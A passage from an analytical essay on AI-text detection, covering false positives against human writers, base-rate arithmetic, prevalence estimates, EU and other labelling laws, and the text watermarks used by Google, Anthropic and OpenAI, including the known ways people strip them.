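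The penalty may also miss the people it is meant for. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite its own college application essays in more literary language, the detection rate fell from 100% to 13%. A propagandist would readily add that instruction, but an immigrant arguing about housing policy in careful second-language English would see no need for it.

Some people who learn that they could be wrongly flagged change how they write. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter whose sample several detectors flagged, told NPR that she now avoids certain words and sometimes leaves out commas to seem more human. If many people did this, detection would become less accurate, because the changes remove some of the differences that detectors rely on.

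### Appeals when nobody can prove authorship

People can only appeal a penalty they know about. Someone whose posts a platform quietly shows to fewer readers may never find out, so a fair system would have to notify them. It would also have to give them evidence they could contest. A plagiarism checker can show the copied source, but, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out, a detector can't cite such evidence. Kirichenko observes that proving one's own authorship is harder than disputing it.

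For longer works, Olagunju proposes that investigators examine drafts, document histories, research files and correspondence, and that nobody be penalised on a detector's score alone. Hao also suggests checking keystroke records, because people pause, backtrack and revise much more when they compose than when they copy out a finished text. The evidence for this difference comes mostly from supervised tests. Few people keep drafts of a forum comment, and a platform that recorded everyone's typing would collect a lot of private data. An operator could also program a bot to imitate human typing.

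A second detector may help less than expected. All seven detectors in the 2023 study wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about 3 of the same essays. Detectors that use similar clues tend to misjudge the same people, so an appeal needs a different kind of evidence.

One way to check a flag is to run the detector on text the person wrote before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If the detector flags that text too, the original flag is probably a false positive caused by the writer's style. This check can't help people who have no old posts, and an operator could buy an old account with a human history.

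A platform could instead decide appeals by whether the account deceives anyone about who is behind it, since that is what matters for covert persuasion. The user could show that a real person holds the account, for example with a personhood credential, and moderators could look for invented identities or links to other accounts. A second-language writer who polishes posts with a chatbot could then win an appeal without proving who chose each word. The platform would have to accept some machine-worded posts from real people.

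If a flag does less harm, an appeal has less to repair. Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that editors should reject submissions they suspect without accusing the writer. Platforms could similarly keep suspicions private while they investigate, although a wrongly suspected writer is still harmed when their submission is rejected or their post is hidden.

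### False accusations against real speakers

An influence operation could also use accusations of AI authorship to discredit real people. Geo News' *Spotting AI writing* (2026) reports that the accusation against Orélien began with an account on X and ended with the loss of a place on the Goncourt longlist. Whether or not that accusation was correct, an operator could make the same one about a dissident's testimony or a campaigner's open letter. Making the accusation takes little effort, and the target can't easily disprove it.

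The accuser can also choose among detectors. *The AI Detection False Economy* (Betts, 2026) reports that an article Betts wrote without AI scored 100%, 78% and 42% on different detectors. Someone who wanted to discredit Betts would quote only the first score. Screenshots of results are also easy to fake. Whitcomb reproduces a message in which Spero asks an X user why they had doctored a Pangram results page. A link to the detector's own report is harder to forge, but it doesn't show whether the accuser altered the text before testing it.

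Some accusers have no working detector. The Productive Indie Fiction Writer's *The New AI Detection Scam Targeting Authors* (2026) describes emails to the author Anne R. Allen from people claiming to represent a detection company. They said AI had generated everything she had written, although about 99% of it was older than modern chatbots, and asked for a large sum to "clean up" her work before someone exposed her. A political operator could similarly set up a website that flags whatever text they choose and publish the results as independent findings.

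Platforms could ignore detector scores that users send in with complaints and test the complete original post themselves. This would prevent a fake score from triggering a removal, but readers who saw the accusation elsewhere might still believe it.

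## What do error rates mean across a whole platform?

A platform that tests posts itself has to run its detector on millions of texts a day, most of them by people nobody suspects of anything. Engineers who look for intruders on computer networks have the same problem. In 2000 Stefan Axelsson argued that an intrusion detector needs a very low false alarm rate, because nearly all the activity it examines is innocent. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), researchers still had no clear idea how low that rate must be.

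### From error rates to precision

A detector's precision, the chance that a machine wrote a text it flagged, follows from its error rates by Bayes' rule. There are two ways to calculate the chance that a random post is both machine-written and flagged, and they must agree:

P(machine) × P(flag | machine) = P(flag) × P(machine | flag).

The vertical bar means "given". Dividing both sides by P(flag), the share of all posts that the detector flags, gives the precision:

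P(machine | flag) = P(machine) × P(flag | machine) / P(flag).

Doing the same for human-written posts and dividing one result by the other gives a version that is easier to use:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (true positive rate / false positive rate).

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector that correctly classifies 95% of machine texts and 95% of human ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written by 95/5, or 19. If half of all essays are machine-written, those odds rise from 1:1 to 19:1, and 95% of flagged essays are machine-written (the detector's precision). If only 1% of essays are machine-written, the odds rise from 1:99 to 19:99, and precision is 16%.

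Suppose, for illustration, that a platform receives 100 million posts a day, 5% of them machine-written, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 4.5 million of the 5 million machine posts and 950,000 of the 95 million human ones. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are machine-written, is 4.5 million out of 5.45 million, or about 83%.

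A carelessly chosen threshold does far more damage. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that on the RAID benchmark, Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flags 23% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.7% at 0.95. On the invented platform, those rates would mean 22 million and 1.6 million wrongful flags a day, respectively.

### Most machine text is harmless

The 4.5 million correct flags include harmless posts, such as a weather report or a job announcement that someone polished with a chatbot, which arguments about false positives usually overlook. If 1 machine-written post in 1,000 is manipulative, meaning that it belongs to a covert attempt to sway readers, there are 5,000 manipulative posts a day, and the detector flags 4,500 of them. Only about 1 in 1,200 of all its flags is then on a manipulative post.

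| Detector | Wrongful flags a day | Precision for machine text | Flags per manipulative post found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% true positives, 1% false positives | 950,000 | 83% | about 1,200 |
| 90% true positives, 0.1% false positives | 95,000 | 98% | about 1,020 |
| 90% true positives, 0.01% false positives | 9,500 | 99.8% | about 1,000 |
| No errors | 0 | 100% | 1,000 |

Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% saves 940,000 human-written posts a day from being wrongly flagged, but it barely helps moderators find the manipulators. Even a tool that identified machine text perfectly would be poor at detecting manipulation. If moderators spent 30 seconds on each of the 5.45 million flags in the first row, they would need about 45,000 hours a day to find those 4,500 manipulative posts.

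A flag narrows the search. A random post on this platform has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being manipulative, and a flag raises that chance about 17-fold. The increase can't exceed 1 divided by the share of posts that are machine-written, so the limit here is 20-fold. If honest people used AI so much that machines wrote 40% of posts, even a perfect detector could raise the chance only 2.5-fold. As machine text spreads, a flag therefore becomes weaker evidence that a post is manipulative, even though it becomes better evidence that a machine wrote it.

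The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1 machine post in 1,000 is manipulative, and there is no good measurement of that rate. If the rate were 1 in 10, 1 flag in 12 would mark manipulation. Review sites may be closer to that higher rate. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) cites Trustpilot's own estimate that it removes about 6% of its reviews as fake, though that figure includes fakes that people write by hand. The example also assumes that manipulative posts are as easy to detect as other machine posts. If their operators disguised them so well that the detector caught only 20%, 1 flag in about 5,400 would mark manipulation at the original rate of 1 in 1,000.

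### How much text is machine-written?

The most detailed recent figures for social media come from a browser extension that Pangram launched in April 2026. It scans posts as users scroll, and they can choose to share the results. PPC Land reports that Pangram analysed 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words and classified 13.8% as AI-generated. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the shares of fully AI-generated posts by length.

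| Platform | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, argues that the true shares of AI text are probably higher than measured, because people who install an AI detector tend to mute accounts that post it. The shares for all posts could still be lower, since the extension ignores posts of under 50 words, which people are less likely to write with a chatbot.

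A detector's reliability also depends on the type of post. On Reddit, 11.6% of top-level posts were AI-generated, while 98.1% of replies were human-written. If machines wrote the other 1.9% of replies, the detector in the example would be correct for 92% of the top-level posts it flagged but only 64% of the replies, which are what the Zurich accounts posted.

An earlier study of Reddit, *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025), found less machine text. It ran Fast-DetectGPT on nine million comments from 2022 to 2024, using a strict threshold and only comments of at least 250 tokens. Discussion forums, the category that includes r/ChangeMyView, had the lowest rates, and the monthly rate on r/politics never exceeded 1.3%. The highest monthly rate was 8.5%, on r/teenagers, where La Cava and colleagues describe machine text as consistently common. But their data begin eleven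 months before ChatGPT's release, so some of the flags may well be errors.

Misses could distort the Reddit figures in the other direction. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that Fast-DetectGPT did not reliably detect machine-written comments. Binoculars did well on comments by GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.94, but reached only 0.70 on those by GLM-5.2, a newer model.

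*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 online articles that 1,528 newspapers published in the summer of 2025. Pangram, two of whose founders took part in the study, labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones, and it was especially high for weather reports. In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. As a check, the team ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 it had labelled AI. GPTZero agreed on 98% of the first group and 78% of the second. The difference is probably because the two products treat mixed text differently.

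Estimates for reviews are less certain. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) relies on Pangram's own detector, and the company adds that 74% of these AI reviews gave five stars. Lerman and colleagues didn't use a detector. Using 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, they compared verified and unverified reviews in the days around OpenAI's price cuts and model releases. Trustpilot links verified reviews to a confirmed purchase or experience. After these events, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, mainly because of the model releases. The team suspects that firms were attacking their rivals. This method can detect a change in behaviour, but it can't show what share of reviews a machine wrote.

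*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026, and on over a third of those dated after ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of pages in all languages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6% on those with the most, so readers probably meet less machine text than a count of pages suggests.

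Studies that count only new articles give higher figures. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that the firm Graphite analysed 65,000 web addresses and found that AI and human articles had been about equally common since late 2024.

### Correcting an estimate for the detector's errors

The share of texts that a detector flags isn't the share that machines wrote, because it includes wrongful flags and leaves out misses. If *b* is the true share,

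flagged share = TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*).

Solving for *b* gives the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, named after a 1978 paper:

*b* = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

On the invented platform, the detector flags 5.45% of posts, and the adjustment recovers the true 5%. If only 0.5% of posts were machine-written, the detector would flag 1.4%, nearly three times the true share. If 40% were machine-written, it would flag 36.6%. For this detector, the raw figure is too high when the true share is below about 9% and too low when it is above that.

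The correction depends on accurate estimates of both error rates. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applies it to scientific papers. It estimates the false positive rate from papers written before chatbots were common but assumes that the detector misses nothing, so it probably underestimates the share of machine text.

Visokay and colleagues show that an error rate measured on one set of texts can be badly wrong for another. They used Open Pangram, a free model from the same company, with its threshold set to flag 1% of human texts in standard test collections. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To check that these were errors and not early machine text, the team ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had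 flagged. This suggests that Pangram 4 wrongly flags only about 1 ordinary web page in 10,000.

The true positive rate is harder to measure because nobody has a large sample of web pages known to be machine-written. Visokay and colleagues relied on test collections and had to exclude one that overlapped with Open Pangram's training data. Including it would have raised the measured true positive rate from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimated share of machine text by about a fifth. The machine-written test texts in languages other than English came from 2023 models, and the detector caught only 36% of them. The team then estimated the error rates and the share of machine text together, allowing the false positive rate to vary with a page's language, length and type of site.

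Even careful correction for detector errors leaves a large disagreement between studies. Visokay and colleagues put the share among English-language pages at 32.8%, more than three times the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found, although both studies used Open Pangram and the same web archive, Common Crawl. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for errors, but applying the adjustment with a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 72.5% raises their figure only to about 13%. The rest of the gap probably comes from choices about thresholds and pages. Pew Research Center, which published the lower figure, chose a threshold that matched the results of Pangram's commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excluded 42% of the archive. Their margin of error for the whole web, from 22.9% to 24.4%, doesn't account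 for such choices.

Researchers can also estimate the machine-written share of a whole collection without classifying individual texts. Suppose a word appears 10 times per 10,000 words in human writing and 30 times in machine writing. If it appears 14 times in a collection, about a fifth of the text is machine-written. Futurism describes a study that used word frequencies this way, with an error below 3.3 percentage points, and found that about 18% of consumers' financial complaints were at least partly AI-generated. This method avoids accusing individual writers, but investigators can't use it to find particular texts to examine.

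### Judging accounts instead of posts

Supporters reply that a platform can pool an account's posts instead of acting on any single one. Suppose a mediocre detector catches 60% of machine posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. The platform checks 20 posts from each account and flags the account if at least five are hits. If the errors are independent and *f* is the chance of a hit on one post,

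chance of flagging the account = 1 − Σ C(20, *k*) × *f*ᵏ × (1 − *f*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 0 to 4,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* posts from 20. With *f* = 0.6 this is over 99.9%, and with *f* = 0.02 it is about 4 in 100,000. If 10,000 of a platform's million accounts post only machine text, the rule flags nearly all of them along with about 40 human accounts.

This approach has some support from La Cava and colleagues, who found that a small fraction of users often produced most of the machine text. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), a system for finding AI-run accounts on social media, uses a similar approach. It runs two detectors on all of a user's tweets and calculates the average, highest and lowest scores and the share of tweets scoring above a threshold, then combines these with other information about the account.

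But errors on one person's posts aren't independent, because a detector can repeatedly misread the same style. Suppose the average false positive rate is still 2%, but 1% of people write in a style that the detector flags half the time, while the rate for everyone else is about 1.5%. The rule now flags about 1,000 of every 100,000 human accounts instead of 4. On the platform with a million accounts, it flags nearly 10,000 human accounts, so only about half of the flagged accounts are machine accounts.

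Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram's false positives clustered on particular websites, apparently because it reacted to the sites' templates.

False positives may be rare when texts are longer and the detector's settings are strict. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. They counted an applicant as flagged if GPTZero confidently labelled even one essay as AI-written. If each essay had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly labelled, this rule would have flagged about 5% of honest applicants. It flagged almost none of the people who applied in the three years before ChatGPT.

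A second detector can also help if it works differently from the first. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, Open Pangram and Binoculars flagged the same 5,278, or 0.3%, close to the 5,422 that Visokay and colleagues would have expected if the detectors' errors were independent. This is more encouraging than the result for seven similar detectors, which all misjudged the same 18 TOEFL essays. But requiring detectors to agree before flagging a text lets more machine text through.

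If an operator mixes in human writing so that each post is equally likely to be written by a human or a machine, the chance of flagging the account falls from over 99.9% to about 79%. The rule also doesn't distinguish covert persuaders from other accounts that post machine text, such as those of executives who use a chatbot to write their LinkedIn updates. To do that, investigators need other evidence, such as signs of coordination.

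### How much error each action can tolerate

A platform can work out how precise its flags must be before it acts on them. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a correct flag and *H* the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting does more good than harm only if

precision > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

A platform has to measure precision against what it wants to stop. The relevant figure is the 83% in the first example if it wants to reduce machine text as such, but 1 in 1,200 if it wants to stop manipulation.

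Errors matter least when investigators sample flagged posts, because a wrong flag wastes only the time spent checking it. If a team drew 12,000 flagged posts at random and spent 30 seconds on each, it would find about ten manipulative posts in 100 hours. That could be worthwhile if each one led to a network of accounts.

Showing a post to fewer people does more harm when the flag is wrong, especially if it happens to the same writer every time. According to PPC Land, a LinkedIn executive has announced that the company will detect AI-generated posts and rank them lower. LinkedIn has also added a button for reporting a post that "seems like AI slop", according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button*. Both measures are meant to reduce dull or generic posts, largely regardless of whether the author has a hidden agenda. If used against covert persuasion, lower ranking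 would penalise about a thousand harmless machine-written posts for each manipulative one.

Removal requires the most precision. Suppose wrongly removing one person's post does as much harm as 99 correct removals do good. Precision must then exceed 99%, and with 5% machine text and a true positive rate of 90%, the false positive rate has to stay below about 0.05%. Jabarian and Imas's policy caps are a way to enforce such a limit. Even at that rate, the platform would wrongly remove about 45,000 posts a day. A forum that bans undisclosed AI text, as r/ChangeMyView does, could defend the correct removals under its own rules. A platform that allows AI text but bans manipulation could not, because most of the machine-written posts it removed would break no rule.

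## How much machine text is marked, and who can check it?

A platform that wants to limit wrongful flags could check posts for watermarks instead of judging their style, because it can choose in advance how often a watermark test will flag unmarked text by chance. But the test detects only text from companies that watermark their models' output, and only someone with access to the right company's detector can run it. Until 2026, Google was the only company watermarking chatbot text on a large scale. European law has since pushed its main rivals to do the same.

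### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that offer generative AI systems, must mark the output, visibly or invisibly, so that software can detect it as AI-generated. Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use such systems, must label certain kinds of AI content for readers when they publish it.

Delbianco and colleagues explain that a provider's marking method has to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, taking cost and the state of the art into account. The marking duty also doesn't apply when a system helps with standard editing without changing the substance of the user's text.

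The labelling duty for text is narrower still. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), it applies to published writing that informs people about issues of public interest, and only if nobody has reviewed it or taken editorial control of it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude’s text*, a law firm's briefing, adds that the review must be genuine and documented, and that someone must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a newspaper can therefore publish an article written entirely by AI without a label, while Claude's watermark can end up in a letter that Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts.

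The exception for editorial control can apply to covert persuasion. The Iranian operators whom OpenAI exposed placed nearly 100 articles in real outlets under invented names. If the editors of such an outlet review an article and take responsibility for it, they don't have to label it, even if they don't know who sent it. A fake news site like DC Weekly couldn't honestly claim the exception, because it hid who was responsible. But the Act's fines, which for these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, are unlikely to deter an anonymous operator in another country.

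Article 50 also requires that people know when they are talking to an AI system such as a chatbot. A bot that poses as a human in forum debates would arguably break this rule, but its operator is already deceiving people and has no reason to comply.

Because "technically feasible" leaves so much open, six independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. By its own terms, the Code is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act. For most content, it asks for both signed metadata and a watermark. For ordinary text it accepts a watermark alone, because pasted text loses its metadata. It requires that watermark only in texts of more than 200 tokens, which is about 150 words, or roughly three times the length of a standard post on X.

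About 190 organisations have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A company that doesn't sign may use other methods but should be able to explain how they satisfy Article 50, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The duties start on different dates:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Labelling by deployers; marking by providers of new systems |
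| 2 December 2026 | Marking by providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | Interoperable watermark detection, so that one provider's tools can work with another's |

### China's labelling rules and California's laws

China's rules, in force since September 2025, cover text more directly than Europe's. Providers must put a visible notice at the beginning, middle or end of chatbot text, and a hidden label in the metadata of any file. Unlike Article 50, the rules also impose duties on social media platforms, which must check uploads for the hidden label and tell readers if they find one. If a platform finds no label but detects other traces of AI generation, it must mark the post as suspected AI content. Chinese platforms therefore have a legal reason to use detectors that analyse wording.

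These labels are easy to lose, since anyone can delete a visible notice and copying the text removes the metadata. A user can also ask the provider to omit the visible notice if the user takes over the duty to label. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months, and that record could help investigators more than the label would.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the same time as Article 50. As passed, it covers images, video and audio from systems with more than a million monthly users, but not text. An older California law, in effect since 2019, does cover text. It bans using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. The law thus bans one kind of covert persuasion without requiring a watermark, but it can be enforced only after someone discovers that the account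 is a bot.

### Which services mark their text

By late 2026 the three best-known chatbot companies had all adopted text watermarks, though with very different coverage.

| Service | Where the provider marks text | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app and website | In text from both | Google's statement covers only the app and website |
| Claude | Worldwide, including for developers and through cloud partners | Six older models under some settings |
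| ChatGPT and Codex | In the EU, for "eligible" users | Rest of the world |
| OpenAI's models through its API | Worldwide, for some models | Off unless the customer switches it on |

Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024 and signed the Code on 24 July 2026, as Search Engine Journal reports.

Anthropic lists 19 Claude models that carry the watermark, going back to Claude Opus 3. Users can't turn it off. Anthropic marks text worldwide, even where the law doesn't require it, because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. In six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. An operator using one of these models through the API could therefore weaken the watermark by changing one of those settings.

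OpenAI announced its plan on 5 October. Rijo reports that the company would add the watermark for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks, and that it did not say which users or models were eligible. API customers, who build their own products on OpenAI's models, can decide how watermarking fits their legal duties. OpenAI presumably leaves this decision to them because the Act puts the marking duty on whoever provides the finished system.

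Nobody has measured how much of the world's machine text carries a watermark. The share that investigators could actually find is smaller in any case, because it also depends on length and editing:

findable share = share from marked services × share long enough to test × detection rate.

Suppose 70% of a forum's machine-written posts come from services that mark text, half of those posts are long enough to check, and the detectors recognise 80% of the ones that are. Investigators with access to every detector would find 28% of the machine-written posts. If machines wrote 5% of all posts, a post with no detectable watermark would still have a 3.7% chance of being machine-written, so a negative result would be only very weak evidence that a person wrote the post.

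### Why OpenAI held back a watermark in 2024

OpenAI had a text watermark ready long before the law required one. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had been debating its release for about two years. In one company survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked text and a rival didn't. Another survey, which OpenAI commissioned in 2023, found that people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. These results are compatible, since someone can want to check other people's text without wanting their own marked.

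In public, OpenAI gave other reasons. People could remove the mark by translating the text or rewording it with another model. They could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words, then delete the characters themselves. This works because the watermark ties each word choice to the tokens just before it, and deleting the characters changes those tokens. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* also mentions the company's concern about non-native English writers.

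That concern differs from the bias of wording-based detectors. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, note that a watermark detector looks for a key and doesn't react to plain vocabulary. But second-language writers rely more on AI to polish their own ideas, so their honest writing will carry the watermark more often, and they will suffer most if readers treat the watermark as a sign of deceit. OpenAI also worried that even a low false positive rate would produce many wrongful flags at ChatGPT's scale.

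The law has since made watermarking less of a commercial risk for OpenAI in Europe. Every large rival that serves Europe must now mark its text, so users there can't avoid watermarks by switching from ChatGPT to another mainstream chatbot. The other objections remain. OpenAI's new watermark, textGrain, is still easy to remove by rewording, and the company has kept it off by default outside the EU to "learn from real-world use and feedback".

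The reaction to Anthropic's worldwide watermark suggests that OpenAI had reason to fear losing customers. The business press reported that Claude users were cancelling their subscriptions in protest. A program advertised as removing the watermark gained more than 10,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

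### Open-weight models and unmarked services

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI add their watermarks in the software that picks each word from the model's probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls that software and can leave the watermark off. Nemecek and colleagues generated marked and unmarked text from two such models by changing one setting.

The Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules but not from Article 50, so a company that hosts an open model for European customers has to mark the model's output. If an influence operation runs the same model on its own machines, nobody else can add the watermark or even know that the model is running. Companies that don't serve the EU market have no duty under the Act.

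These gaps matter more for covert persuasion than their market share might suggest, because an operator who wants to avoid watermarks needs only one unmarked model that writes well enough. If services with 90% of users marked their text, a watermark search could find up to 90% of the text from people who choose a chatbot without thinking about watermarks, but it would find a smaller share of influence operations.

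### Which models influence operators have used

There is no full count of the models used in influence operations. The cases already described involved both commercial and privately run models, and today's default settings would have marked little of the text they produced.

| Case | Model | Would today's defaults mark the text? |
|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly, 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-3 | No, if the operators used the API |
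| CopyCop, 2025 | Llama 3, run privately | No |
| Zurich experiment, 2024–25 | Included a fine-tuned GPT-4o | No for GPT-4o, unless the team switched marking on |
| Russian front in Latin America, 2026 | ChatGPT | Only if OpenAI treated the users as being in the EU |
| Iranian invented journalists, 2026 | ChatGPT | Only if OpenAI treated the users as being in the EU |

The last two rows show a weakness in marking by region. The law is meant to protect readers in Europe, but OpenAI's default depends on where the writer is, and people who run foreign influence operations usually work from outside Europe. They might also disguise their location. Anthropic's worldwide default doesn't have this gap, though the company adopted it because it couldn't limit its watermark to Europe.

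The table probably exaggerates the use of ChatGPT, because nobody has logs like OpenAI's for privately run models.

These cases still give supporters of marking some encouragement. The Russian and Iranian operators used ChatGPT in 2026 although they could have run an open-weight model and OpenAI had been exposing such operations for years. They evidently found it convenient enough to accept that risk. If all mainstream services marked text everywhere, such operators would have to stop using those services, reword everything or risk leaving a mark. The extra work would be small for a government, but operators as careless as those behind DC Weekly and CopyCop would probably not bother to remove an invisible watermark.

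Providers already have their own logs, so the benefit would go mainly to outsiders. A newsroom, for example, could test a suspicious site's articles without asking an AI company to search its records.

Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, objects that the law targets a threat that never really materialised and will mostly burden people who use AI properly. Honest users will indeed produce nearly all the marked text, but how much this harms them depends on what happens after a positive result. If a newsroom uses the result to decide which site to investigate, an honest writer loses nothing, but a platform that hid every marked post would mostly be hiding honest ones.

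### A separate detector for each provider

A positive result on Anthropic's detector shows only that Claude probably contributed to the text. Other companies use different keys and sometimes different methods, so the detector can't detect their marks. The problem grows when many companies offer the same open-weight model. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies hosting a model such as DeepSeek's, each with its own key. Anyone checking a suspicious post would have to submit it to a hundred detectors.

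Checking so many keys also causes a statistical problem. If each detector has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags an unmarked human text is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

To bring this back to 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%. A stricter threshold misses more marked text unless the texts are longer. Under the normal approximation, the length needed to catch 80% of marked texts is proportional to (*z* + 0.84)², where *z* is the threshold in standard deviations. Going from 1% to 0.01% raises *z* from 2.33 to 3.72, which roughly doubles the length, so a watermark that was just detectable in a 150-word comment would need about 300 words.

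Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* gives 2 February 2027 as the Code's deadline for interoperable detection. Such detection could at least remove the need to visit every provider's website, since a shared service could pass a text to all the detectors without any company revealing its key. The service would still need to set thresholds for the whole set of detectors, because letting each company set its own would produce the 63% above. Google has named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in watermarking across different systems. OpenAI already uses Google's SynthID for images and audio, but chose its own method for text.

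### Restricted or public detectors

The public can check whether an image or audio clip came from OpenAI, but not whether a text did. OpenAI approves access to its text detector case by case, for researchers and expert organisations. The tool reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and reveals nothing about the user or the conversation. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools. Some businesses that have to check their own Claude output can also use it.

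Neither company names social media platforms among the intended users, but the lists are only examples, so a platform might still get access. Platforms are best placed to test posts before many people have read them. A fact-checker who tests a post after it has spread can help an investigation but can't reach everyone who saw it.

*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own output* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, who proposed one of the first text watermarks while at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools.

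Public detectors would let readers check a stranger's long post, and let people accused of using AI check their own text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that when a company wrongly attributes someone's text to its model, that person can currently challenge the result only through the company's own tool. Wide access would also let researchers measure how often detectors fail on real text.

One argument against public access to the detector is that operators could test each draft and reword it until the mark disappeared. Diaa and colleagues' attackers removed the mark from most documents this way, though they usually lost too much of the content. Keeping the detector private makes this harder, but a thorough rewrite by a model that doesn't mark its text often removes the mark without any testing.

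OpenAI's stated reason is the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. A teacher might take a negative result as proof that a student wrote an essay, or a positive result as proof of cheating when the student had only asked for a translation. The Code allows restrictions on text detectors if their results are unreliable, but only until better detectors exist. In the meantime, verified experts with a legitimate need must still have useful access.

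Some designs would let anyone check a text, but not forge the mark, by hiding a digital signature in the wording. The software redrafts each short stretch of text until its hash matches the next part of the signature, and readers check the result with a public key. However, changing a few words can damage the signature, and an operator can use the public key to confirm that the text no longer passes. A company could instead let anyone submit a limited number of texts and give accredited researchers full scores. That would slow down an operator who tests thousands of drafts, though the operator could get around the limit by using many accounts.

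### What outsiders can verify

Restricted access also makes it hard to judge whether providers' watermarks work as claimed. Nemecek and colleagues sort claims about Claude's watermark by the evidence needed to settle them. Outsiders can already test whether it adds hidden characters or extra tokens, and the evidence so far is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it doesn't. They can't settle whether it affects Claude's writing, or how much editing it survives, unless Anthropic releases matched samples or gives them a suitable detector.

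Checking other claims would require an independent auditor. Some users suspect that the watermark identifies them, which Anthropic denies. The published method encodes no information about the user, but a company could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by finding the key that matches. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company does this. Such keys would help investigators trace influence operations but also help governments trace dissidents.

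Nobody outside Google or Anthropic can switch off their watermarks for a comparison, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 questions three times, once with the watermark, once without it from the same random starting point, and once without it from a different starting point. The third answer showed how much a model's output varies anyway. On prose, the watermark changed perplexity by 0.3% on average, no more than ordinary variation. On programming problems, it lowered the share of correct answers by three percentage points for Llama and made no measurable difference for Gemma.

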